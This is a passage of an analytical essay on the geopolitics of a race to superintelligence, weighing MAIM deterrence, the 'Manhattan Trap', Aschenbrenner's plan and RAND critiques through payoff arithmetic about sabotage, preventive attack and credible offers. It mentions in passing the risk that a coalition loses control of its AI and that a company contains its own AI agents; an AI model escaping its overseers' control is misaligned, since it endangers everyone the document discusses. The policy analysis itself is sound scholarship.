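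"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) argues that a country's bid for superintelligence endangers other countries whether it succeeds or fails. A country that controls a superintelligence can overpower its rivals, and one that loses control of it puts everyone in danger. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project without first working out which outcome is more likely.

An offer of good terms is less effective if the rival fears that the coalition will lose control of its AI, because the coalition can keep its promises only if the AI obeys it. Suppose the rival fully believes the offer of 0.4 but thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the coalition will lose control, leaving everyone with nothing. It then expects 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 if it doesn't attack. With an even chance of success, it attacks if its losses from doing so would be below 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.28) = 0.11, a limit more than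 twice as high as before. Visible progress on safety could therefore reduce the rival's incentive to attack in a way that diplomacy can't.

Hendrycks and colleagues described how a worried government might escalate. It would begin with espionage to learn how far the project had got. It might then turn to covert sabotage, and to open cyberattacks if that failed. The next step would be physical strikes on data centres, which they thought would probably be unnecessary, and the last would be wider hostilities or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

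They expected these threats to produce a form of deterrence, which they named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which discourages countries from using weapons they already have, MAIM is supposed to discourage them from trying to build a dominant AI at all. They thought sabotage was easy enough that MAIM already described the relationship between the leading AI powers. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of attack.

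If the argument is right, an AI Manhattan Project like the one the US-China commission had recommended four months earlier would provoke the attack it was meant to make impossible. Hendrycks and colleagues objected that its supporters assume rivals will accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of everyone's death, without trying to prevent either. They argued that an open push for a superweapon would be more likely to provoke countermeasures and so weaken the security it was supposed to provide, and that a project on that scale would be too conspicuous to hide.

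Besides deterrence, "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes nonproliferation and continued American competition in AI. Nonproliferation is aimed mainly at terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track the materials for nuclear weapons, protect model weights from theft, and require safeguards that make AI systems harder to misuse. The United States and China could both want this, since neither gains if a terrorist group can design a virus. To stay competitive, the United States would use AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces, and make more of its own chips so that it depended less on Taiwan.

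Competition may be hard to keep separate from a bid for dominance. American companies already use AI to write software and improve their models, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that this may be the early stage of an intelligence explosion. A company could hand nearly all its research over to AI, the step that most alarms Beijing, even if no government had decided to seek dominance. Chinese intelligence officers might then have to judge whether the company was developing a commercial product or a superweapon.

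### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against a race to superintelligence using the assumptions of those who favor one. It accepts, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence will give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. On those assumptions, a government that sees its rival will soon be able to disarm it has a strong reason to attack.

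They expected the attacker to use limited means, such as a cyberattack, conventional weapons or perhaps tactical nuclear weapons, and to gamble that Washington would not respond with full force. The attack would have to come before the superintelligence was finished, because a decisive advantage would leave rivals unable to protect themselves afterwards. They cited a war game about an AI race in which the players who fell behind regularly turned to military conflict. This is weak evidence of what governments would do, because players risk nothing real, but it does show that people who think through the problem often arrive at this option.

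Better security would not solve the problem. If spies can steal the project's work, the rival keeps up and the lead disappears, but if they can't, the rival may conclude that only force will stop the project. Aschenbrenner wanted to move the core researchers to a secure site, but Katzke and Futerman pointed out that centralising a project in this way makes it more vulnerable to a single attack.

They could see only three situations in which a country might race without a serious risk of war:

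- Its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean. In that case they aren't racing, and the country has no need to race against them.
- It conceals how close it is. Katzke and Futerman thought this unlikely, because its use of electricity, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers would all give it away.
- Its rivals think they have a good chance of winning, so they would rather compete than fight. But then the race is close and leaves no time for safety.

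Their reasoning about unsuspecting rivals is the least convincing of the three. A government that expects its rivals to understand the stakes eventually might want to finish before they do. China may be close to unsuspecting, since its government shows no sign of a crash program. But the United States would lose this advantage if Congress openly funded a race to superintelligence.

A difficulty for Aschenbrenner's plan is that a longer lead gives China more reason to attack, because China can see more clearly that it will lose. The current lead of a few months leaves China some hope of catching up, but it is too short for a long pause. Pausing would also give rivals more time to attack. If the coalition stopped for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, they would have six more months in which to do so.

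Katzke and Futerman concluded that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if it could be confident that the other would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their table gives the 2 to the country that held back, but their explanation shows that they meant the opposite.)

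Suppose a country thinks the other will hold back with probability p. It can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Holding back is better when

10p > 1 + p, which means p > 1/9.

A country would need to be only 11 per cent confident that its rival would hold back before doing the same. That figure is so low because Katzke and Futerman gave a lone racer a payoff of only 2. They thought victory was worth little because the winner would have to avoid a war, keep control of its AI and prevent a dangerous concentration of power at home. A country that valued a lone victory at 9 would need to be more than 50 per cent confident before holding back. If a lone victory is worth more than 10, the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

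They also acknowledged that it might be rational for a government on the verge of success to go ahead. In their example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so if it cares only about its own survival, it builds. But if building also carries an independent 15 per cent chance of a ruinous attack, the total chance of disaster rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5 per cent, and holding back is safer. Whether racing is rational can therefore depend on how likely the rival is to attack.

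### Aschenbrenner's concession

Aschenbrenner agreed with much of this. In Situational Awareness he wrote that, at least at first, "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous". He expected one of the most unstable international situations in history, in which new weapons would repeatedly upset deterrence.

He was particularly worried about Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. He compared this to a Cold War in which most of the world's uranium lay under Berlin. Some analysts thought China would be ready to invade by 2027, about when he expected AGI, and he saw a real chance that the last stage of the race would take place during a world war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* likewise warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. A war over Taiwan could damage the coalition's AI effort and also win China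 territory it already claims.

He expected others to race anyway, so he did not conclude that the United States should hold back. He wanted it to get through the dangerous period safely by protecting its data centres and making its rivals a timely offer.

Protection makes sabotage less likely to succeed, and the offer reduces what a rival would gain if it did succeed. The two strengthen each other in the earlier example, as the table shows.

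| Situation | Chance sabotage succeeds | Rival's share without successful sabotage | Rival attacks if the cost is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection and no offer | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Protection only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Believed offer only | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

The project would be difficult to protect. Aschenbrenner's security measures were aimed mainly at spies. Guards and vetting can keep out a thief or a hostile employee, but they do much less against missiles, or against attacks on the power stations and foreign factories that the project depends on. America's nuclear weapons may therefore protect an American data centre better than its guards do, because they deter open attacks, though they offer little protection against sabotage that nobody can trace.

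The timing of the offer is just as hard to get right. Aschenbrenner would wait to make it until the United States was clearly going to win, but an offer can prevent an attack only if rivals know its terms while they can still attack. If the coalition announces the terms earlier, rivals who think they might win have less reason to accept them. The coalition could publish an offer at the start and keep it open, so that rivals would always know what defeat would mean. But the commitment problem gives them reason to doubt that the coalition would honor it.

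### Why a war might not come

The RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) used three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to examine how the pressure to attack might lead to war over AGI. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. The study's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps that conclusion.

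There are several reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Although *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* is mostly a warning, it points out that superintelligence is still only theoretical and that leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail to end the leader's program. And the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. When Israel carried out preventive strikes on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

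Fearon himself doubts that AI would produce the kind of shift in power that his theory treats as most dangerous. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that the University of Pennsylvania institute commissioned with RAND, he argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers the similar points that China has time to respond if AI takes months or years to move from human level to superintelligence, and that nuclear deterrence would be hard to defeat even then.

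A country that expects to keep its nuclear deterrent has less to fear from losing the race. It could refuse the worst terms, so it might expect a share of 0.35 after defeat instead of 0.1. With an even chance of success, it would then attack only if the cost were below 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075.

The second and fourth premises are therefore in tension. The evidence that a lead in AI would not overcome nuclear deterrence makes the coalition's plan less promising, but it also makes a preventive attack less likely. Critics who argue both that the lead would not be decisive and that it would provoke a war need to explain why rivals would fight to prevent a decisive lead that wasn't going to happen.

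One reason is that rivals might misjudge the danger. Nobody can count AI capability the way satellites count missiles, and tests measure it poorly. Two governments could therefore look at the same project and reach very different conclusions about its military value. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even an unfounded fear of being disarmed could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. They might also risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. The temptation to attack would be greatest if they could see the rival's AI systems going through an intelligence explosion.

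Leaders' beliefs about AI may affect the chance of war more than AI's actual capabilities. Import AI, a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, drew a dilemma from the RAND study. Policymakers need to know how powerful AI may become, but a preventive attack is more likely when leaders expect AI to transform the balance of power. Public predictions of complete dominance encourage that expectation, whether or not they are correct.

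Burdette and Demelash also found that a country would be more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The country with AGI would know what it stood to lose, and might have new weapons that its rivals lacked. A democratic coalition that got AGI first would have to decide whether to attack a Chinese data centre to keep its monopoly, much as some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union while only the United States had the bomb. If Beijing expected such an attack, it would have another reason to act before the coalition finished its AI.

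Sabotage may be likely even if war is not, because a government risks much less by covert sabotage than by war. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) found that in a game the United States and China play only once, the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Conditions for cooperation could emerge when the model included risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misaligned AI. The one-round result is probably too pessimistic for governments that expect to deal with each other for decades, because a country caught in sabotage today can suffer for it later. But a government that believed its rival was about to gain a permanent advantage might no longer expect a later round.

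## Would threats of sabotage keep the peace?

If MAIM worked as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped, it would be good for peace but bad for the coalition's plan, because threats of sabotage that stopped Beijing from racing would stop Washington too. If the threats deterred no one, the coalition would have to build its AI under attack.

### A forecast and a policy

MAIM can be read as a forecast of what governments will do or as a policy for them to adopt. TIME's article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* presented it as both, predicting that MAIM would "become the default regime" and urging readers to prepare for it. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, wants policymakers to "put this strategy into action".

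In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney, who both worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, complained that the original paper blurred the difference between its forecast and its recommendation. A reply posted under their essay admitted that the paper could have been clearer. According to the reply, the forecast is that governments can already watch and cripple the huge data centres behind the best AI, and have good reason to do so. The recommendation is that governments keep those data centres vulnerable, even when technology makes them easier to hide or protect.

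Some objections affect only one of these claims. If Chinese leaders never come to believe in superintelligence, the forecast is wrong, but a supporter of the policy could try to persuade them. If threats of sabotage make war more likely, governments would be unwise to adopt MAIM, but they may still drift into it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default. It rates them as probably safer than an international arms race, though countries could still build AI that nobody controls.

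### What deterrence needs

A government deters another from an action by making that action less attractive. Deterrence by denial makes the action likely to fail, as when a country arms an ally against invasion. Deterrence by punishment makes the action not worth taking even if it succeeds, as with the threat of economic sanctions. MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, since the threat is to ruin the AI project itself.

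David Abecassis works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned about superintelligence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), in which he spoke for himself and not for the institute, uses deterrence theory to list seven conditions for a threat to work. Nobody must be able to take the unwanted action without crossing a red line, and the country making the threat must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. That country also needs the means and the will to carry out the threat. The threatened harm has to outweigh the possible gain, and the country under threat has to care about what it stands to lose and gain. One can add that escalation must stay under control and that a country that holds back must not suffer for it.

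The comparison with nuclear deterrence looks like this:

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| A visible violation | Satellites and radars detect a missile attack | Spies have to judge what is happening inside computers |
| An agreed red line | A nuclear attack | Perhaps fully automated AI research, which companies approach by degrees |
| The means to respond | Submarines survive to destroy the attacker's cities | Hackers and missiles can damage data centres, perhaps only for a while |
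| Control of escalation | Decades of procedures, and fear of retaliation on both sides | A proposed ladder of responses that no one has tried |
| Safety in restraint | A country that doesn't attack gives its enemy little reason to attack | A country that stops may fall behind |

Wildeford and Delaney made a similar comparison and concluded that MAIM lacks most of what makes nuclear deterrence work. Michael Mazarr, a RAND political scientist, raised a more basic objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writing that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War. Peace had depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas under MAIM each side is constantly ready to strike first.

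Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered that the nuclear parallel was only meant to help explain MAIM. They said MAIM works by pre-emption and compared it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. It therefore doesn't need a retaliatory force that can survive an attack, and it can work even when nobody knows who carried out the sabotage.

This is a fair answer to critics who reject MAIM simply because it differs from nuclear deterrence. But it also gives up the best evidence that a balance of threats could last, which was the long peace between nuclear powers. The comparison with Iran has its own problems, because Iran could not threaten the United States with nuclear weapons, and years of threats and sabotage did not persuade it to stop enriching uranium. The example shows that a strong country can attack a weaker one's program, but it does not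 show that two nuclear powers can restrain each other.

### Seeing a violation

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, thought the main weakness of sabotage threats was that governments can't see what their rivals are doing. He set out four problems in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

Governments can count chips and data centres more easily than they can track ideas, but a better algorithm may matter as much as more hardware. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. Progress may also come too quickly for spies to report it and leaders to respond. The work takes place in many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States. And a spy who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal some of it, so the rival has reason to treat the spying as an attack.

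A government could therefore miss a real bid for superintelligence or mistake something harmless for one. Arnold's example was an American official who sees China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service and orders sabotage. Even good intelligence would often produce such mistakes if real bids are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one large AI project in 20 is a bid for dominance. If spies recognise 90 per cent of the real bids and wrongly raise the alarm about 10 per cent of the other projects, the share of alarms that are correct is

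(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32.

About two alarms in three would be false. Arnold feared that the uncertainty could reinforce itself. If a government thinks its rival is suspicious of it, it may expect an attack and decide to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja agreed that poor visibility makes conflict more likely. They answered that it does so in any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that MAIM would improve matters by encouraging governments to accept inspections. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which published both Arnold's criticism and this reply.)

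The answer is a good defence of the forecast, since governments would be just as short-sighted without a theory of deterrence, but it is a weaker defence of the policy. A government that has prepared attacks and told its officials when to use them can act on a false alarm much faster than one that hasn't. The promised inspections also come late. Abecassis noticed that the argument is circular, because a country is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections it can't tell when to carry out the threat.

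Espionage could partly break this circle. If the Harrises are right about how badly American laboratories protect their secrets, Beijing may already know enough to make its threats believable. Washington probably knows less about Chinese work. It can study the models that Chinese companies release, but Arnold expected Chinese laboratories to be much harder to infiltrate, because they work closely with a government that faces few limits on surveillance at home. So the side that is behind may know more about its rival, which helps MAIM while the United States leads but would become a problem if China secretly took the lead.

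### Drawing the line

The clearest red line Hendrycks has proposed is "intelligence recursion", meaning fully automated AI research that could set off an intelligence explosion.

Abecassis thought this was about the last moment to respond, because the same systems that write ordinary software one month might design a weapon against a nuclear arsenal the next. He also pointed out that companies are moving toward automated research in small steps. Suppose AI does 5 per cent more of the research each quarter. No single increase seems worth risking a war over, so the rival lets each one pass until AI does all of the research. Strategists call this salami slicing, and Wildeford and Delaney raised the same objection.

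Hendrycks and Khoja replied that in most projections an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also denied that deterrence needs an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has brought down the American power grid. Governments could clarify their thresholds in talks, and if talks failed, a government could use a small act of sabotage to show a rival that it had gone too far.

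Vague threats can deter, but the power grid is a favourable case because a blackout would be sudden and obvious to both sides. Automated research has no comparable event. A small act of sabotage is also a poor warning if its target mistakes it for a software fault or blames someone else. Hendrycks and Khoja said that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who was responsible. That is true if the purpose is to ruin a training run, but a government that wants to warn its rival has to let the rival know who was behind the sabotage.

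Wildeford and Delaney used the same American policy to make the opposite point. They argued that the 2018 review of US nuclear policy, which allowed for a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, gave China a reason to hesitate before sabotaging an American AI project. If ambiguous threats protect the power grid, they may also protect the data centres connected to it.

Abecassis preferred to draw the line much earlier, at producing advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Satellites can find a large data centre, and inspectors can count chips. But the same data centres run commercial AI services, so governments would have to give up a good deal of harmless and profitable AI to avoid crossing the line. In 2026, American companies were planning the largest data centres in history, which suggests that such a rule would struggle to win support.

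### How much time does sabotage buy?

Abecassis also doubted that sabotage could stop a determined country. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved copy if something goes wrong. If a saboteur begins corrupting a model on day 30 and the engineers notice on day 90, they lose about 60 days. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, the American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but did not stop them. He acknowledged that this was a limited sample.

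Stuxnet, a computer worm that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, is the best-known case of a government using software to sabotage another's strategic program. It made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds while showing the operators normal readings. Abecassis estimated that it affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program differ widely. In 2012 The New York Times reported that Obama administration officials privately put the delay at 18 months to two years, and that other experts were more sceptical. Ivanka Barzashka argued in the RUSI Journal in 2013 that the worm had done little lasting harm to the program, because Iran's output of enriched uranium grew during the same period. Iran might have expanded faster without Stuxnet, so growing output doesn't prove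 that the worm failed, but nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

Bombing can also leave the length of the delay in dispute. After the United States struck three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, an early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by a few months, while the Pentagon soon claimed one to two years.

An attack on AI chips as limited as Stuxnet would achieve very little. A project that lost 11 per cent of its chips would need about 112 days (100/0.89) for a training run that should have taken 100. The longer delays reported for Iran would matter much more. If the United States leads by six months, an 18-month delay to its project would put China a year ahead.

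So "only a delay" can be enough for the country that is behind, if the delay is longer than the lead. Stealing the leader's weights can serve the same purpose, as the reply under Wildeford and Delaney's essay pointed out, because the threat to a rival comes from the gap between the two countries' systems. But a country that uses sabotage to get ahead becomes the next target. If both keep attacking, both slow down. *Against racing to AGI* counts this as an advantage of MAIM over an ordinary race, in which each side tries to slow its rival while speeding up its own work. Researchers could use the extra time to make AI safer, although a laboratory under constant attack would probably spend some of it on repairs.

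Holding a project back indefinitely is harder. A saboteur who causes a six-month delay has to do it again every six months, and each attack shows the defenders a weakness they can fix. The targets may also get smaller. A comment on a later review by Delaney estimated that improvements in methods cut the cost of training a model of given ability about threefold a year. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would then cost

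$1 billion / 3⁵ ≈ $4 million

five years later. A government could hide a $4 million project almost anywhere. The newest models would still need enormous data centres, but a country that only wanted to reach today's danger level would not.

Hendrycks and Khoja answered part of this. They hoped only that MAIM would delay superintelligence for some years, until governments could agree on something more stable. They also pointed out that a data centre costing billions of dollars and giving off huge amounts of heat is hard to bury, and that powerful states could block the supply of chips for months or years. If they are right about the chips, sabotage could cause a useful delay in the 2020s, even if it could not in the 2030s. However, an attack on the supply chain would not affect chips that a project had already installed.

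### Keeping the fight small

Mazarr had developed his objections with two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They found the threat behind MAIM hard to believe. As Mazarr later summarised their argument, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Because neither could tell when the critical moment had arrived, each would watch the other with near paranoia, a situation they called "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

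Delaney's IAPS review of the debate adds several steps to the ladder of escalation that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described. China might hire criminals to cut cables or damage power connections, or assassinate leading researchers. It might also go beyond conventional missile strikes and use tactical nuclear weapons against AI facilities, or set off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across the United States.

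This ladder seems to have a gap in the middle. According to Delaney, China apparently can't strike the American mainland with missiles that Washington would know were conventional. American officers who saw such missiles coming would have to decide within minutes whether a nuclear war had begun. If cyberattacks failed, Beijing might therefore have to choose between accepting defeat and doing something that looked like a nuclear attack.

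*Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which it calls "dangerously unstable". Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advised governments not to harden their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney noted that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race might go further, forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity and building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

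This advice is hard to reconcile with the rest of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's strategy. They also wanted laboratories to keep model weights away from terrorists, and a company can't easily let Chinese intelligence in while keeping everyone else out. Companies also have other reasons to tighten security. The steps OpenAI took in September 2026 to contain its own AI agents may also make its systems harder for foreign hackers to break into.

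Covert attacks can be dangerous even if nobody retaliates. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that a country may enter a crisis without knowing that an enemy has already compromised its systems. Each side might then expect to win a war, the attacker because it had planted the sabotage and the target because it hadn't found it. The United States and the Soviet Union took decades to work out procedures for avoiding accidental nuclear war, and nothing comparable exists for rivals with AI more capable than people.

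Hendrycks and Khoja answered that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence. A government that feared for its survival would lash out with or without MAIM, and an agreed escalation ladder would at least let it begin with measures milder than a missile strike. They rejected the RAND charge that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", because in their view the country seeking total dominance is the aggressor. They also expected opinion to change, arguing that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

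A graduated response is probably better than none, and governments have kept cyber conflicts below the level of war for many years. But this answer assumes that the two governments understand the steps of escalation in the same way. Washington treats training AI as normal business, so it would see an attack on a data centre as an attack on American companies and American soil, even if Beijing considered it self-defence. Norms may change by the time the danger is obvious, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, but the first crisis may come before they do.

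### What does a country gain by stopping?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised a further objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quoted in their reply. They argued that a country loses its AI program whether it halts the program under threat or ignores the threat and suffers sabotage. If the losses are the same, it might as well continue the program and risk sabotage.

An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100 and today's situation at 0. If saboteurs wreck its project, it loses 10 in wasted money and effort. With a chance q that sabotage succeeds, it can expect

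100(1 − q) − 10q = 100 − 110q

from racing. If stopping leaves it where it is today, the threat deters it only when q is above 100/110, or about 91 per cent. The table shows what happens when stopping is costly, or when the attacker adds a heavier punishment.

| Value of stopping | Loss if sabotage succeeds | Sabotage deters if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 91% |
| 0 | 100 | 50% |
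| −10 | 10 | Never, because stopping costs as much as being sabotaged |
| −50 | 10 | Never |
| −50 | 100 | 75% |

The RAND objection corresponds to the third row. In the last two rows, the government fears that its rival will pull ahead if it stops, so restraint looks like a defeat. Only a severe punishment can deter it, which would mean attacks on things other than AI. Abecassis reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He argued that denial alone probably can't outweigh the prospect of world domination, and that a turn to punishment carries a much higher risk of escalation. He acknowledged that leaders may be more cautious than such calculations suggest, since many would avoid a gamble that could cost them a huge investment or start a war.

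Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM could be useful even against a government determined to race. That government would have to spend money on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. If rivals tied their threats to fully automated research, it might choose a slower and safer method. This last point largely answers the RAND objection, because the government would no longer have to give up its whole AI program. It could keep its chatbots, scientific tools and most of its research, so it would lose much less by stopping than by being sabotaged. But it would need to be confident that its rival was keeping to the same limit.

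David Tan's model of the race, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows why fear of a shared disaster can't by itself stop countries from racing. Each country faces the same danger whether it or its rival deploys AGI first, so the danger doesn't change the advantage of going first. Suppose the first country to deploy gains 100, the other gains nothing, and whoever deploys creates a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each country loses 1,000. The first country can expect 100 − 100 = 0, and the other 0 − 100 = −100, so going first is better by 100. If the loss would be 5,000 instead, they can expect −400 and −500, and going first is still better by 100.

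This depends on each country assuming that its rival will deploy the AGI if it doesn't. In an earlier model, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) let countries choose whether to race, and they found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI would exceed the winner's gain. Tan attributed the difference to timing, because his model begins when the race is already under way. China did not appear to be racing to superintelligence in 2026, so the earlier model may still be the better guide, but if the United States openly announced a crash program, Tan's could become the right one.

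A threat of sabotage doesn't cancel out in the same way, because it applies only to the country that goes ahead. Tan found that a large enough penalty on unsafe developers could restrain the race. In his model with two countries, the penalty has to be twice the loss that one of them would suffer in the catastrophe. No collection of data centres is worth that much, so sabotage would have to work mainly by making victory unlikely, and the table above suggests how reliable it would have to be.

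### Would resilience be safer?

Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, reverses much of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington would watch Chinese progress closely and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would disperse, conceal and defend its AI facilities, and prepare the rest of society for AI-enabled attacks, so that no enemy could expect to gain much by striking. Frelinger and Mueller proposed a similar strategy, "AGI Rideout."

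Mazarr could recommend this because he expected superintelligence to arrive through "a thousand incremental steps", earlier in some fields than in others. A country ahead in AI for writing software might have no great advantage in biology, and its discoveries would still take years to become weapons, so no single moment would justify a desperate attack. He cited reports that Chinese experts also saw the competition as gradual.

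Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that hidden and hardened AI projects frighten rivals into attacking. Whether they do probably depends on the second premise of the coalition's plan. If a lead in AI can't disarm a nuclear power, China can safely let the United States protect its data centres, just as each nuclear power lets the others protect their submarines. MAIM would then add danger for little benefit. If a lead can disarm a nuclear power, a well-protected American project would leave China with only the most violent options, and Mazarr's promises would be hard to believe. The evidence on nuclear deterrence supports Mazarr for now, though he conceded that mistaken beliefs could also lead to attacks.

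In his review for IAPS, Delaney tried to put numbers on the forecast. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gave a 60 per cent chance that China would respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives

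0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

Delaney described this 25 per cent as the chance that MAIM would slow AI by at least six months. But by his definitions, the chance of such a delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also gives way. The difference, roughly 17 percentage points, is the chance that China's sabotage works but the United States does not give way.

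These are one analyst's judgements, and readers who commented on the review disagreed in both directions. One put the overall chance at about 60 per cent for milder forms of sabotage, and expected years of low-level cyberattacks that neither side would escalate. Another doubted that the Chinese leadership would ever be confident enough in the threat to risk a war. He thought older members of the Politburo would find superintelligence outlandish, and that the heads of Chinese technology companies could always assure them that China was only a little behind.

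## Could rivals agree on terms, before or after one side wins?

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both expected rivals to settle once they saw they could not win. Aschenbrenner also argued that an earlier settlement would fail, because each side could cheat and would expect the other to. If he was wrong, the coalition could get terms without winning first and would have less reason to race.

### Why the winner's promise is hard to believe

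The coalition would promise noninterference just as it became free to interfere, which is the commitment problem in an extreme form. Aschenbrenner's own essay, Situational Awareness, would give officials in Beijing grounds to doubt this promise. He wrote that superintelligence would let its owner crush opposition, and that anyone would struggle to resist "the terrible temptation to use this power". He hoped that the American constitutional tradition would help. But a foreign government has no vote in American elections, so it would have to trust Americans to restrain their own leaders.

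Even honest enforcement would cause disputes, because the most likely places to hide an AI project are military bases and intelligence agencies. China would call searches of these sites interference, while the coalition would say China had agreed to them.

Some governments that gave up weapons in return for promises were later attacked. Libya abandoned its nuclear program in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's foreign ministry said at the time that the earlier deal had been a trick to disarm Libya before an invasion. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain pledged in 1994 to respect its borders, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014. A newly elected leader can also abandon a predecessor's agreement. President Trump left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although inspectors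 had reported that Iran was keeping to its limits.

The political scientist John Ikenberry gave reasons for more optimism in *After Victory* (2001). He argued that the winner of a great war can make its power acceptable by tying itself to institutions in which weaker countries have a say. He thought democracies are better at this because outsiders can watch their debates and lobby their officials. His best example is the order the United States built after 1945, in which West Germany and Japan did prosper. But both had been defeated and occupied, and their new governments wanted to join. Aschenbrenner's offer would go to an undefeated Communist Party that wanted to stay in power.

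Amodei's version is even harder to believe, because the coalition would openly hope to change how its rivals govern. Even if it promised not to attack, a ruler who accepted its terms could expect it to treat his fall as a success. A coalition that dropped the aim of making its rivals democratic would be easier to trust, but it would give up much of what Amodei wanted the lead for.

### What could make the offer credible

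The coalition could share benefits before it had won, including some that it couldn't take back. Once Chinese factories know how to make a new drug, no later president can take that knowledge away. Washington can, however, cut off access to a model running in an American data centre, as it did in June 2026 when it blocked Anthropic's foreign customers from using two models. So the coalition would gain more credibility by giving away designs than by selling subscriptions. But the gifts that would protect a rival best, such as chip factories or the weights of advanced models, would also shorten the coalition's lead. Medicines are safe to give, but they can't protect China if the coalition later breaks its promises.

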